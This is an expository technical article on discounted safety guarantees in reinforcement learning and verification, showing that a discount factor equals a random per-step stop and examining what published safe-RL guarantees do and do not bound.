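# The Discount Factor as a Per-Step Termination Probability in Safety Claims

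## What is a discounted safety guarantee, and why do people use one?

A discounted safety guarantee is an upper bound on the risk that a system fails, computed so that a failure counts for less the later it comes. Researchers give such guarantees in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and reward, and in formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. These systems, such as a robot or a controller in a plant, behave partly at random and may run for a long time.

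A failure at step t has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A failure that never happens has weight zero. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 has weight of about 0.37, and one at step 1,000 has weight of about 0.00004. Discounting makes the risk much easier to compute and to learn from data, but it also means that a system can have a very small discounted risk and still be certain to fail.

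### Three measures of the same risk

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities for moving between them or staying put at each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. For example, a machine can be working, failed or shut down. At each step, a working machine fails with probability p = 0.001, shuts down with probability q = 0.009, and otherwise keeps working. Once it has failed or shut down, it stays in that state.

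A Markov decision process extends a Markov chain by letting an agent pick an action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state depend on that action. For example, the machine might run fast, with the numbers above, or slowly, which lowers p to 0.0001 and leaves q unchanged. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the present state, such as "always fast", the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain again.

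The states that count as failure form the unsafe set, which here contains only "failed". The first-failure time τ is the first step at which the system is in the unsafe set, and it is infinite if that never happens. Each of the usual measures of risk is a summary of τ. Undiscounted reachability, P(τ < ∞), is the probability that the system ever fails. Finite-horizon reachability, P(τ ≤ N), is the probability that it fails within N steps. Discounted reachability is the expected weight of the failure:

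E[γ^τ] = γ·P(τ = 1) + γ²·P(τ = 2) + γ³·P(τ = 3) + …

(A system that starts in the unsafe set has τ = 0 and discounted reachability 1.) For a machine that starts out working, the probability of failing at exactly step t is (1 − p − q)^(t−1)·p, and summing the series gives all three in closed form:

- P(τ < ∞) = p/(p + q)
- P(τ ≤ N) = p/(p + q) · [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]
- E[γ^τ] = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p − q))

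| Policy | Ever fails | Fails within 100 steps | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fast | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Always slow | 0.011 | 0.0066 | 0.0052 |

A discounted guarantee is a claim that E[γ^τ] is at most a small number δ. With δ = 0.05, the claim narrowly holds for the fast machine, even though one in ten fast machines eventually fails. The discounted figure cannot exceed the undiscounted one, because no weight exceeds 1. It rises towards the undiscounted figure as γ approaches 1, but how close γ must be to 1 for the two figures to nearly match depends on the chain.

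### One equation, one solution

Nobody computes these numbers by summing over all possible futures. The standard method is to write an equation that links the risk in each state to the risk in the states that may follow it. Let h(s) be the probability of ever failing from state s, and M(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. Then h(s) = 1 in the unsafe set, and everywhere else

h(s) = Σ M(s, s′)·h(s′).

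This equation has more than one solution in the example. A machine that has shut down stays shut down, so its equation is h = h, which every number solves. If we give that state the value c, the equation for the working, fast machine gives 0.1 + 0.9c. The correct value, c = 0, gives a failure probability of 0.1, but c = 1 also satisfies the equations and gives a failure probability of 1.

*On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states that reachability probabilities are always the least solutions of such equations, and the only solutions if the process has no "end components", groups of states where the system can stay forever. In an example from *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), two states lead into each other, and as a result any value above 0.5 for the starting state satisfies the equation. Verification tools avoid this problem by first finding the end components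 and collapsing them, which works well provided one knows exactly which transitions are impossible.

Discounting removes the problem without any such preparation. From a safe state, the first-failure time is one step more than the first-failure time counted from the next state, so the discounted risk v satisfies

v(s) = γ·Σ M(s, s′)·v(s′)

outside the unsafe set, and v(s) = 1 inside it. For the machine that has shut down this reads v = 0.99v, and only v = 0 will do.

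The general reason the equation has only one solution is that its right-hand side is a contraction. Take any two guesses at v that differ by at most d in every state. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so after one pass through the equation the guesses differ by at most γd. A pass leaves solutions unchanged, so the gap between any two solutions must be zero. Repeating the calculation from any initial guess also converges to the solution. At γ = 0.99, an initial error of at most 1 falls below 0.001 after 688 passes. The same argument holds if the agent takes the best or the worst action at each step instead of following a fixed policy.

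The problem is more pressing in reinforcement learning because the agent has no table of probabilities. It corrects its estimate for one state using its own estimate for the next, and without a contraction these corrections are not guaranteed to converge. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which is about the safety of humanoid robots, gives this as the reason for not learning from the undiscounted safety equation directly, and instead uses a discounted equation from Fisac and colleagues. (Their equation tracks a margin of safety rather than a probability, but γ plays the same role.) In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) work with the probability itself, training agents that must stay safe while adapting to an unfamiliar task. They start from the probability that the agent never violates a constraint, observe that its equation is in general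 not a contraction, and switch to a discounted version, which equals 1 − E[γ^τ]. They prove that the discounted version's equation is a contraction with factor γ and has a unique solution.

The effect of discounting depends on which event is discounted. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts a success, namely the agent's safe arrival at a base set of states before any failure. Late successes then count for less, so the discounted figure understates the chance of success and is conservative. If failures are discounted instead, the figure understates the danger.

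### Small errors in the transition probabilities

In practice the probabilities in M are estimates. For undiscounted risk, an error too small to notice can change the answer completely.

Take away the shutdown state, so that the machine either works or has failed. If its per-step failure probability is exactly 0, its undiscounted risk is 0. If the failure probability is 0.000001, the chance of surviving N steps is 0.999999^N, which goes to zero as N grows, and the undiscounted risk is 1. Nothing lies between the two: any positive failure probability, however small, gives a risk of 1. At γ = 0.99 the discounted values are 0 and

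0.99 × 0.000001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0001.

The two machines are hard to tell apart by testing. It takes about three million steps to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure from the second machine, and if the failure probability could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of steps is enough. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to prove that no number of samples, fixed in advance by the size of the problem and the confidence required, is enough to certify that a system is sure to reach a desirable target. In its three-state example, the only way into the target is a transition of probability ε, and until that transition appears in the data, the system looks just like one that never reaches the target. The paper shows that certification becomes possible if one assumes a known lower bound on every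 nonzero transition probability.

Undiscounted safety also makes it hard to learn a good policy. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) describe an agent in a safe state with two actions, one perfectly safe and the other with a tiny probability δ of leaving the safe state for good. Without knowing δ, the agent cannot set in advance a number of trials that will reveal which action is safe, and repeating the wrong one will almost surely take it out of the safe state eventually. In an earlier paper, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, an overlapping group (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved more generally that no learning algorithm for undiscounted safety can promise a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of mistakes bounded in advance without reference to the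 transition probabilities. Such algorithms do exist for discounted rewards. In the two-action example, discounting helps because both actions score well if δ is small enough, even though the agent still can't tell them apart.

The same problem occurs outside toy examples. Verification tools often merge states that behave almost alike, and they can use a "bisimilarity distance" to decide which ones to merge. This distance is the smallest probability, over all ways of running two states side by side, that their observable labels ever differ. It is an undiscounted reachability probability, and it jumps in the same way. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two states whose distance jumps from 0.05 to 1 as soon as one transition probability rises above zero. The paper keeps the undiscounted distance and adds a polynomial-time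 test for whether it is continuous at a given model.

For discounted reachability there is an explicit limit on the damage. Suppose that in every state the estimated row of transition probabilities differs from the true row by at most ε in L1 distance, meaning that the absolute differences add up to at most ε. Then the estimated discounted reachability is off by at most

γ(ε/2)/(1 − γ).

To prove the bound, let v be the true discounted risk, v̂ the estimated one, and D the largest difference between them in any state. Part of the difference at a given state comes from averaging v with the wrong probabilities. The true and estimated rows of transition probabilities each sum to 1, so subtracting ½ from every value of v doesn't change this part. The shifted values lie between −½ and ½, so this part is at most ε/2. The rest comes from averaging v̂ in place of v, which contributes at most D. Both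 parts are multiplied by γ, so D ≤ γ(ε/2) + γD, and solving for D gives the bound.

This is a version of the "simulation lemma", which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Paying a reward of 1 at every step from the failure onwards, and multiplying the total by 1 − γ, turns their statement into the one above. They also show that it is loose when errors are large, because the argument lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step until it has misplaced more than there is. Their sharper bound, translated in the same way, is

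γ(ε/2)/(1 − γ + γε/2),

which never exceeds 1. No better bound is possible, and the pair of machines above shows why: a machine with failure probability 0 and one with failure probability ε/2 differ by exactly this amount. With ε = 0.000002 the two formulas agree to three digits, at 0.000099. With ε = 0.02 the simple one gives 0.99, which is useless, and the sharp one 0.50.

Even with discounting, the data must determine the probabilities very accurately. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the simple bound guarantees the discounted risk to within 0.001 only if every row has at most about one part in 100,000 of its probability in the wrong place. At γ = 0.999 the requirement is ten times stricter, and the simple bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999999 the machine that fails once in a million steps has a discounted risk of about 0.5. So the discounted risk is stable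 at γ = 0.99 because discounting gives almost no weight to the steps at which this machine is likely to fail.

A fixed deadline would also limit the errors. Lobel and Parr's argument implies that the risk of failing within N steps is off by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)^N, or roughly Nε/2 when that is small. But the risk would then depend on the number of steps remaining as well as the state, and in general so would the best action. A discounted risk depends only on the state, which makes it easier to train a neural network to estimate it.

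### The argument from distant bugs

In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) proposed that engineers discount future errors as economists had long discounted future payoffs. They argued that, for a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the far future is "less troubling than a potential bug today". They defined discounted versions of the bisimilarity distance and of properties that verification ordinarily treats as true or false. They also cited two mathematical benefits: small changes to a system cause only small changes in its discounted properties, and one can compute the values to any desired precision.

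A follow-up from the same year, *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003), separates the two reasons for discounting. First, discounting measures how well a system meets a specification, so a system that works for a long time before breaking scores higher than one that breaks at once, even if both are bound to break. Second, it makes the result a continuous function of the numbers in the model, which the paper proves for every discount factor below 1.

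The second motive is mathematically sound on its own. The first is a preference for late bugs over early ones, which has some merit because a late bug leaves more time to find it, patch it or retire the system. But this preference does little to determine the weights. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, let the weight of an event i steps away be any strictly decreasing function that tends to zero. Any such function, for instance 1/(i + 1), respects the preference as well as γ^i does. The preference also gives no reason to set γ to 0.99 rather than 0.9999. And a bug can be less troubling without being any less likely to occur, which is a serious problem if the discounted number is going to appear in a safety claim.

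The machine that fails once in a million steps satisfies a discounted guarantee of 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. If its operator switches it off after a hundred steps, the chance that it has failed by then is also about 0.0001. If nobody switches it off for a million steps, the chance is 63 percent. The guarantee is the same in both cases. γ can be read as the chance at each step that the run continues, which brings the length of the run into the guarantee, but real runs end for reasons unrelated to γ. What can an operator conclude from the discounted number about a real deployment?

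## Why does discounting equal stopping at random?

Suppose an operator tosses a biased coin before every step. With probability γ the run continues, and with probability 1 − γ the operator switches the system off for good. The system reaches step t only if all t tosses come up "continue", which has probability γ^t. Discounting gives a failure at step t this same weight. The discounted risk is therefore the ordinary probability that the system fails before the operator switches it off.

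At γ = 0.99, the machine that fails once in a million steps has a discounted risk of 0.0001. The coin stops it with probability 0.01 per step, ten thousand times its failure probability, so the machine fails before the coin stops it in about one run in ten thousand, which matches the discounted risk. An operator who actually ended runs with such a coin could take 0.0001 as the probability of failure per run.

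### The proof

Call the start of the run step 0, and let T be the last step the run reaches. Stopping is geometric, which means that P(T = t) = (1 − γ)γ^t for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Adding up these probabilities from t onwards gives

P(T ≥ t) = γ^t.

Count the first-failure time τ as if nobody ever stopped the system. The system then fails during the run if τ ≤ T. To find the probability of that, split it by the step at which the failure happens:

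P(τ ≤ T) = Σ P(τ = t and T ≥ t)

= Σ P(τ = t)·P(T ≥ t)

= Σ P(τ = t)·γ^t

= E[γ^τ].

The second line holds because the coin is independent of the system, and the third uses the formula for P(T ≥ t). Cases where the system would never fail add nothing to either side, because a run with γ below 1 is certain to end.

The same identity has a safety form. Splitting by the step at which the run stops, instead of the step at which the system fails, gives

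P(τ > T) = Σ P(T = t)·P(τ > t) = (1 − γ)·Σ γ^t·P(τ > t).

Li and colleagues define their discounted safety value as the sum on the right and prove that it equals the probability on the left. A discounted guarantee of δ therefore means that a run under geometric stopping has probability at least 1 − δ of ending without a failure.

In this sum, P(τ > t) is the probability that the system has been safe at every step up to t, not just at step t. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) proves a similar formula for an agent trying to reach a target state. There, the sum of (1 − γ)γ^t over the steps at which the agent is in the target equals E[γ^τ], with τ now the arrival time, because the proof counts the agent as being in the target at every step from its arrival on. Without that convention, the sum can be far too small. For example, a robot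 arm that strikes a worker and then swings back is in the unsafe set for only one step. The sum is then (1 − γ)γ^τ, the probability that the run stops at exactly the step of the collision, which at γ = 0.99 is a hundredth of the correct weight. So once the system enters the unsafe set, it has to be counted as staying there, even if it actually recovers.

### The same result with an added state

One can also build the coin into the system. Add a harmless state called "stopped", which the system never leaves. In every state outside the unsafe set, multiply all the transition probabilities by γ and send the remaining 1 − γ to "stopped". Then forget about discounting and ask for the ordinary probability h that the new system ever fails. It is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 in the stopped state, and everywhere else

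h(s) = γ·Σ M(s, s′)·h(s′) + (1 − γ)·0.

This is the equation for the discounted risk. It also gives another explanation for why that equation has only one solution. The new system can stay forever without failing only in the stopped state, where the value is known to be 0.

Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, use a more general version in which each state has its own stopped copy, because the payoff in their games depends on where play stops. For safety, every stop without a failure is worth the same, so one stopped state is enough. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe this simpler version, in which the agent enters a terminal state with probability 1 − γ at every step and earns nothing after that.

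The discounted risk is the probability that the agent fails before it stops. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study a similar problem for controlled systems, such as an aircraft that must reach its destination before it hits anything. They prove, under some technical conditions, that an agent can achieve the highest possible chance of reaching the target first with a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. One condition is that the process ends whatever the agent does, which the fixed chance of stopping at each step guarantees. If the unsafe set is treated as the target, the theorem describes the highest probability of failure that any policy can produce.

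For an example, consider a pump that is normal, worn or failed. A normal pump becomes worn with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays normal. A worn pump fails at the next step with probability 0.5, and otherwise a mechanic restores it to normal. Let γ = 0.9, and write a and b for the discounted risks of a normal and a worn pump. The discounted equations are

a = 0.9·(0.9a + 0.1b)

b = 0.9·(0.5a + 0.5).

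The first gives a = 0.474b, and putting this into the second gives b = 0.572 and a = 0.271.

Now build in the coin. The new transition probabilities are:

| From | To normal | To worn | To failed | To stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Worn | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

A normal pump eventually either becomes worn or stops, and it becomes worn first with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10) = 0.474. From there it fails with probability 0.45, so it goes from normal to failed without a repair with probability r = 0.474 × 0.45 = 0.213. It has the same probability of becoming worn and getting back to normal. Since it may go through any number of repairs before it fails, its total probability of failing is

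r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r) = 0.271.

The two answers agree. Without the coin the pump is certain to fail sooner or later, so its undiscounted risk is 1.

### Which steps count

The identity depends on conventions about the first and last steps. Here the start is step 0, and the operator tosses the coin before the first action, so at γ = 0.9 one run in ten ends before the system has done anything. The average value of T is then γ/(1 − γ) = 9, and counting the start gives an average run of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps, the effective horizon.

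Li and colleagues use the same conventions. In their recursive equation, the discounted safety of a safe state is 1 − γ plus γ times the average discounted safety of the next state. A safe state scores 1 − γ even if every available action leads straight to failure, because the coin may end the run before the agent acts.

If the operator always allows the first action and starts tossing the coin after it, reaching step t takes t − 1 tosses. For a system that starts safe, the probability of failing during the run is then E[γ^τ]/γ, which raises the pump's risk from 0.271 to 0.301. If instead a failure at the last step of the run does not count, the risk is γ·E[γ^τ], or 0.244 for the pump.

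At γ = 0.99, the choice between these conventions changes the discounted risk by only about 1 percent, but that can determine whether a system meets its limit. The machine with p = 0.001 and q = 0.009 has a discounted risk of 0.0497, just below a limit of 0.05. If the first action always goes ahead, its risk is 0.0503, just above it.

Formulas can also look different and mean the same thing. Dewanto and Gallagher add up rewards from step 0 to step T_max − 1, where T_max is geometric. This sum includes every step, because T_max is the number of steps in the run, which is at least 1, and T_max − 1 is therefore the last step, called T here.

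Whether the start state counts matters only if it might be unsafe.

### What the proof assumes

The formula P(T ≥ t) = γ^t requires a constant stopping rate, so a run that has already lasted s steps must have the same chance of lasting t more as a new run has of lasting t. If G(t) is the probability of reaching step t, then G(s + t) = G(s)·G(t), and so G(t) = G(1)^t. Only a constant stopping rate has this property. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the continuous-time version, in which a constant stopping rate λ leads to a survival function of exp(−λt).

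Other weights correspond to other ways of stopping. For example, the weight 1/(t + 1) is the chance of reaching step t if the run ends with probability 1/2 at step 0, 1/3 at step 1, 1/4 at step 2 and so on. Here, the longer a run has lasted, the less likely it is to end at the next step.

The stopping rate must also be known, not just constant. Schultheis and colleagues model uncertainty about a constant rate with a gamma distribution. Averaged over that uncertainty, the survival function is hyperbolic, so it falls like a power of t, much more slowly than any exponential. The expected stopping rate falls as the run gets longer, since a run that has lasted a long time probably has a low rate.

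The proof uses independence to split P(τ = t and T ≥ t) into a product. This requires that knowing when the run will stop gives no information about when the system would fail. The assumption fails if a power cut both ends the run and disables the brakes, or if an agent knows when its run will end and takes more risks near the end. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may describe termination inaccurately if termination depends on states or actions. They give someone shutting down a robot as one example of termination beyond the agent's control, but this fits the assumption only if the person is not reacting to what the robot does.

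The stop must also be harmless, which is why the stopped state has the value 0. Suppose that stopping itself causes a failure with probability c, as it might for a drone that loses power in the air. The total risk is then

E[γ^τ] + c·(1 − E[γ^τ]).

For the machine with a discounted risk of 0.0497, c = 0.1 gives a total of 0.145. When the discounted risk is small, nearly every run ends in a stop, so the total exceeds the discounted risk by almost all of c.

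### How long is a step?

A stopping rate of 0.01 per step says nothing about time until someone specifies how long a step lasts. Suppose that a controller acts once a second and γ = 0.99, so that runs last 100 seconds on average. If engineers now make it act twice a second, the operator tosses the coin twice as often. To describe the same deployment, two tosses must together have a probability of 0.99 of coming up "continue", so the new γ is √0.99, or about 0.995. In general, if runs end at a rate λ per second and a step lasts Δ seconds, then

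γ = exp(−λΔ).

This is the survival function that Schultheis and colleagues give, evaluated after one step.

The table shows what happens if someone forgets the conversion. The machine fails with probability 0.001 each second, and it never shuts down by itself.

| Step length | γ | Average run | Discounted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.99 | 100 seconds | 0.090 |
| 0.5 seconds, γ converted | 0.995 | 100 seconds | 0.090 |
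| 0.5 seconds, γ unchanged | 0.99 | 50 seconds | 0.047 |

In the last row the risk has almost halved, although the machine is exactly as dangerous as before. (Even with the conversion, the first two figures differ slightly in the fourth decimal place. If a stop and a failure fall in the same step, the model lets the stop come first, and shorter steps lead to fewer such ties.)

For a controller running at 50 steps per second, γ = 0.99 means an average run of two seconds, while an average run of an hour requires a γ of about 0.999994. If the steps vary in length, a constant stopping probability per step does not generally give a constant stopping rate per second, so no single conversion between the two is exact.

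### Where the idea comes from

The theory of stochastic games began with a random stop and not with a discount factor. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players move through a set of states, with one paying the other at each step. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes, sets out the model. For each state and each pair of moves there is a positive probability that the game ends. If s is the smallest of these probabilities and M the largest possible payment, the expected total can be no larger than

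M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

Shapley's proof that the game has a value uses a contraction with factor 1 − s, which comes from the chance that the game ends at each step. If every stopping probability equals 1 − γ, the bound becomes M/(1 − γ) and the contraction factor becomes γ, as in the discounted safety equation.

In Shapley's model, the payoff is the undiscounted sum of the rewards, and at each step the game ends with whatever probability the transitions to a next state leave over (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012, *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*). People nevertheless often call these games "discounted stochastic games". Shapley made termination part of the definition, and *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later considered games in which play never ends.

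Gimbert and Zielonka describe Shapley's interpretation differently, with a single payment at the end that depends on the state in which the game stops. For a constant γ, the two schemes differ only by a factor of 1 − γ, and each gives one way to write the discounted risk. A penalty of 1 added to the running total at the time of failure, τ, has the expected value E[γ^τ]. A single penalty at the end of the run, equal to 1 if the system has failed by then, has the expected value (1 − γ)·Σ γ^t·P(τ ≤ t). These values are equal because a permanent failure counts at every step from τ onward.

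The standard reference for the equivalence is Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes*. Dewanto and Gallagher cite its Proposition 5.3.1 for the statement that, if the run ends at an independent geometric time, the expected total reward equals the expected discounted reward. As with risk, this holds because the agent collects the reward at step t only if the run gets that far, which has probability γ^t. The proposition covers any bounded rewards, and the identity for risk is the special case where the only reward is a 1 at the moment of failure.

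### What happens as γ approaches 1

As the stopping rate goes to zero, runs get longer, and the discounted risk approaches the undiscounted risk. This is easy to prove for a fixed policy. The weight γ^τ tends to 1 if τ is finite, and is 0 for every γ < 1 if τ is infinite. No weight exceeds 1, so the average weight tends to the probability that τ is finite, which is the undiscounted risk.

For the pump, the discounted risk is 0.271 at γ = 0.9, 0.817 at 0.99, 0.978 at 0.999 and 0.998 at 0.9999. A normal pump fails after 22 steps on average. Most runs at γ = 0.9 end before the pump fails because they average only 10 steps, while few do at γ = 0.999, where runs average 1,000 steps.

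Krakovna and colleagues prove the limit for an agent that chooses its policy to make reaching a state as likely as possible. This is harder than for a fixed policy because the best policy can change with γ. Their result follows from two bounds on the highest discounted probability. It can never exceed the highest undiscounted probability, and it is at least as large as the discounted probability under the policy that is best without discounting. The limit for that fixed policy is already known and equals the upper bound, so the highest discounted probability has the same limit. The problem is much harder with two opposing players. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A solution for stochastic games*, note that it took more than 20 years before Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the values converge.

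A safety engineer wants the lowest risk. If there are finitely many states and actions, the lowest discounted risk tends to the lowest undiscounted risk as γ approaches 1, because it is enough to compare finitely many policies, each with one fixed action per state. This can fail with infinitely many actions. Suppose an agent can choose any whole number n at the start and is certain to fail after n steps. Its undiscounted risk is 1 for every n, but its discounted risk is γ^n, which it can bring as close to zero as it likes by choosing a large enough n. The lowest discounted risk is therefore zero for every γ below 1.

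## Which published guarantees rest on this reading?

Several methods in safe reinforcement learning define safety with a discount factor, which their authors often describe as a random stop. They do this for mathematical reasons, either to make an equation solvable or to give a discounted number a meaning. None of the works below presents the stop as a description of how people switch off a deployed robot. Some of the guarantees limit a probability, others fix only the sign of a safety margin, and the strictest doesn't depend on the discount factor.

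### Averaged chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that something goes wrong. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, look for the policy that earns the most reward subject to

(1 − γ)·Σ γ^h·P(safe for h steps) ≥ 1 − δ,

where h runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The left-hand side averages the probability of safety over runs of every length, with weight (1 − γ)γ^h on length h. At γ = 0.99, lengths below 100 get 63 percent of the weight and lengths above 500 get less than 1 percent. A policy that always fails at step 500 therefore satisfies the constraint with δ = 0.01.

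The paper proves that this constraint is equivalent to a limit on expected discounted cost, E[γ^τ] ≤ δ, where the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it enters the unsafe set at step τ. (The definition counts safety up to step h − 1, but the proof counts it up to step h. Read literally, the definition ignores a failure at the last step of a run, which gives γ·E[γ^τ] ≤ δ.) The result is useful because many algorithms already exist for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit.

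Wagener and colleagues say that this average arises naturally because one can also write the discounted reward as an average of undiscounted totals, with the same weights. The weights in the safety constraint thus come from the discount factor for rewards. This is convenient, but it ties together two largely unrelated choices. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent plans further ahead also makes the average run in the safety constraint ten times longer.

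Their algorithm, SAILR, trains the agent alongside a backup policy, for example one that brakes. For each action the agent proposes, SAILR estimates the discounted risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If this exceeds the risk of following the backup policy straight away by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. The agent receives a penalty for each action that triggers a takeover, so it learns to avoid them. After training it runs without the backup policy, and its discounted risk is at most

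(estimated risk of the backup policy) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here σ limits how far the risk estimates can fall short from one step to the next, and ε is the gap between the trained agent and the best policy in the penalized problem. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent can give up as much as η of safety at every step, and a run under geometric stopping has 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A threshold of η = 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 it adds 1, which makes the bound useless.

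The theorem is about deployment, which here means only that the agent runs without the backup policy, not that it runs for any particular length of time. The paper mentions a physical stop, an external kill switch, as a possible backup policy that the intervention rule triggers, not as the source of γ.

The theorem's conditions matter in practice. In one experiment with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, SAILR used a rule of thumb to decide when to intervene. The robot broke no constraints in training but was then consistently unsafe without the backup policy. The paper suggests this was probably because the rule rejected every available action in some states, a case the theorem excludes.

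*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same average to a milder kind of failure. Exceeding many of a robot's limits, such as its joint torque limit, is bad but not fatal. At each step, the paper's model makes a random draw to decide whether the run "survives". The probability of survival, α, falls as the violation gets worse. In the experiments, α = exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how strict the model is. The constraint requires that, with probability at least ρ, the run survives every draw up to a geometrically distributed time T.

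If α is 0 in the unsafe set and 1 everywhere else, the probability of survival is 1 − E[γ^τ], and the constraint is the one that Wagener and colleagues use. If α is between 0 and 1 in the unsafe set, the probability of survival is no longer the probability of avoiding violations. For example, if every run breaks a limit exactly once, at step 0, where α is 0.9, the probability of survival is 0.9 but the probability of avoiding violations is 0.

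The constraint does still limit how often large violations occur. Let G be the total violation up to time T, so that the probability of survival is E[exp(−λG)]. Every run in which G is at least b lowers this average by at least 1 − exp(−λb), and so

P(G ≥ b) ≤ (1 − ρ)/(1 − exp(−λb)).

With ρ = 0.95 and b = 1/λ, this gives 0.079, so at most 8 percent of runs can build up a total violation of 1/λ before the random stop. The expected total has no similar limit. Milosevic and colleagues construct a two-state example in which the expected total violation grows without limit while the probability of survival stays the same, because a run that doesn't survive counts the same however large its violation.

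The paper describes the constraint as averaged survival "rather than hard pointwise safety", distinguishes termination in the model from physical failure, and offers no hard guarantee about individual actions. In one of its two algorithms, a failed draw doesn't end the run. The agent stops earning reward, which shapes what it learns, but the simulator and the controller carry on. This "virtual termination" was used to train a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, with the incentive to survive fixed in advance instead of adjusted to reach a chosen ρ. The result was judged mainly by how realistic the humanoid's gait was.

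### A learned probability of staying safe

Li and colleagues want what they call perpetual safety, but they train the agent on its discounted version. They say openly that they introduce this version for "algorithmic and analytical convenience". In its defense they prove that, for any fixed policy, the gap between the two vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1, but the theorem doesn't say how large the gap is at any particular value below 1. (They use separate discount factors for safety and reward, which avoids the problem with SAILR's shared γ.)

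A neural network estimates the discounted value, and the agent uses this estimate to filter its actions. If the agent proposes an action with an estimated safety below 1 − δ, a second policy, trained only for safety, takes over. The paper describes δ as a small constant for numerical stability, not as the risk that the designers accept. Even with a perfect estimate, the agent's chance of staying safe forever could be far below 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, for example, the filter would accept an action that makes failure unavoidable if the failure was at least 459 steps away.

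The experiments use a half-cheetah that has to keep its speed below a limit. In one task it must run forwards or backwards as fast as it can. In the other it must match a target speed between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5, so half the possible targets conflict with the limit. The safety measure is the number of unsafe time steps per episode, averaged over three training runs. The paper's method keeps this number near zero. A standard method with no safety mechanism breaks the limit often, and a variant that constrains the expected cost breaks it less often but still has well above zero unsafe steps.

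This measurement differs from the quantity in the theory, where a failure is permanent, because the cheetah can go too fast for a moment and then slow down. The count is still informative about the probability of failure, because an episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step. If the average were 0.02 unsafe steps per episode, at most 2 percent of episodes could contain a violation. But the paper gives neither the safety discount factor nor the episode length, so a reader can't tell whether the test episodes were longer or shorter than the runs that the discounted value describes.

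### What does the sign of a safety margin guarantee?

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can stay safe. It uses a safety signal ℓ rather than a probability. The signal is positive when the system is in the unsafe set and zero or negative otherwise. For a robot that has to stay half a meter away from a wall, ℓ could be 0.5 minus its distance from the wall in meters. The value of a state under a given policy is the highest signal the system will ever reach from that state. A value of −0.3 means the robot will always keep at least 0.3 meters more than the required distance, and a value of 0.2 means it will at some point come 0.2 meters too close.

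The sign of this value shows whether the system ever fails, and its size shows by how much, but neither is a probability. If the system's motion is deterministic, the probability of failure from any state is 0 or 1.

The discounted version, which *λ-Reachability* takes from Fisac and colleagues, is

V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·max{ℓ(x), V(x′)},

where x′ is the next state. The paper interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends and only the present signal counts, and otherwise the worse of the present signal and the future value counts. This resembles the argument for probabilities, but V is a mixture of margins, and its sign now depends on γ.

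Suppose the signal is −1 until the system crashes and +1 from then on. In a state n steps before the crash, the equation gives V = 2γ^n − 1. At γ = 0.99, V is positive up to 68 steps before the crash and negative any earlier, so a system that is certain to crash in 69 steps looks safe.

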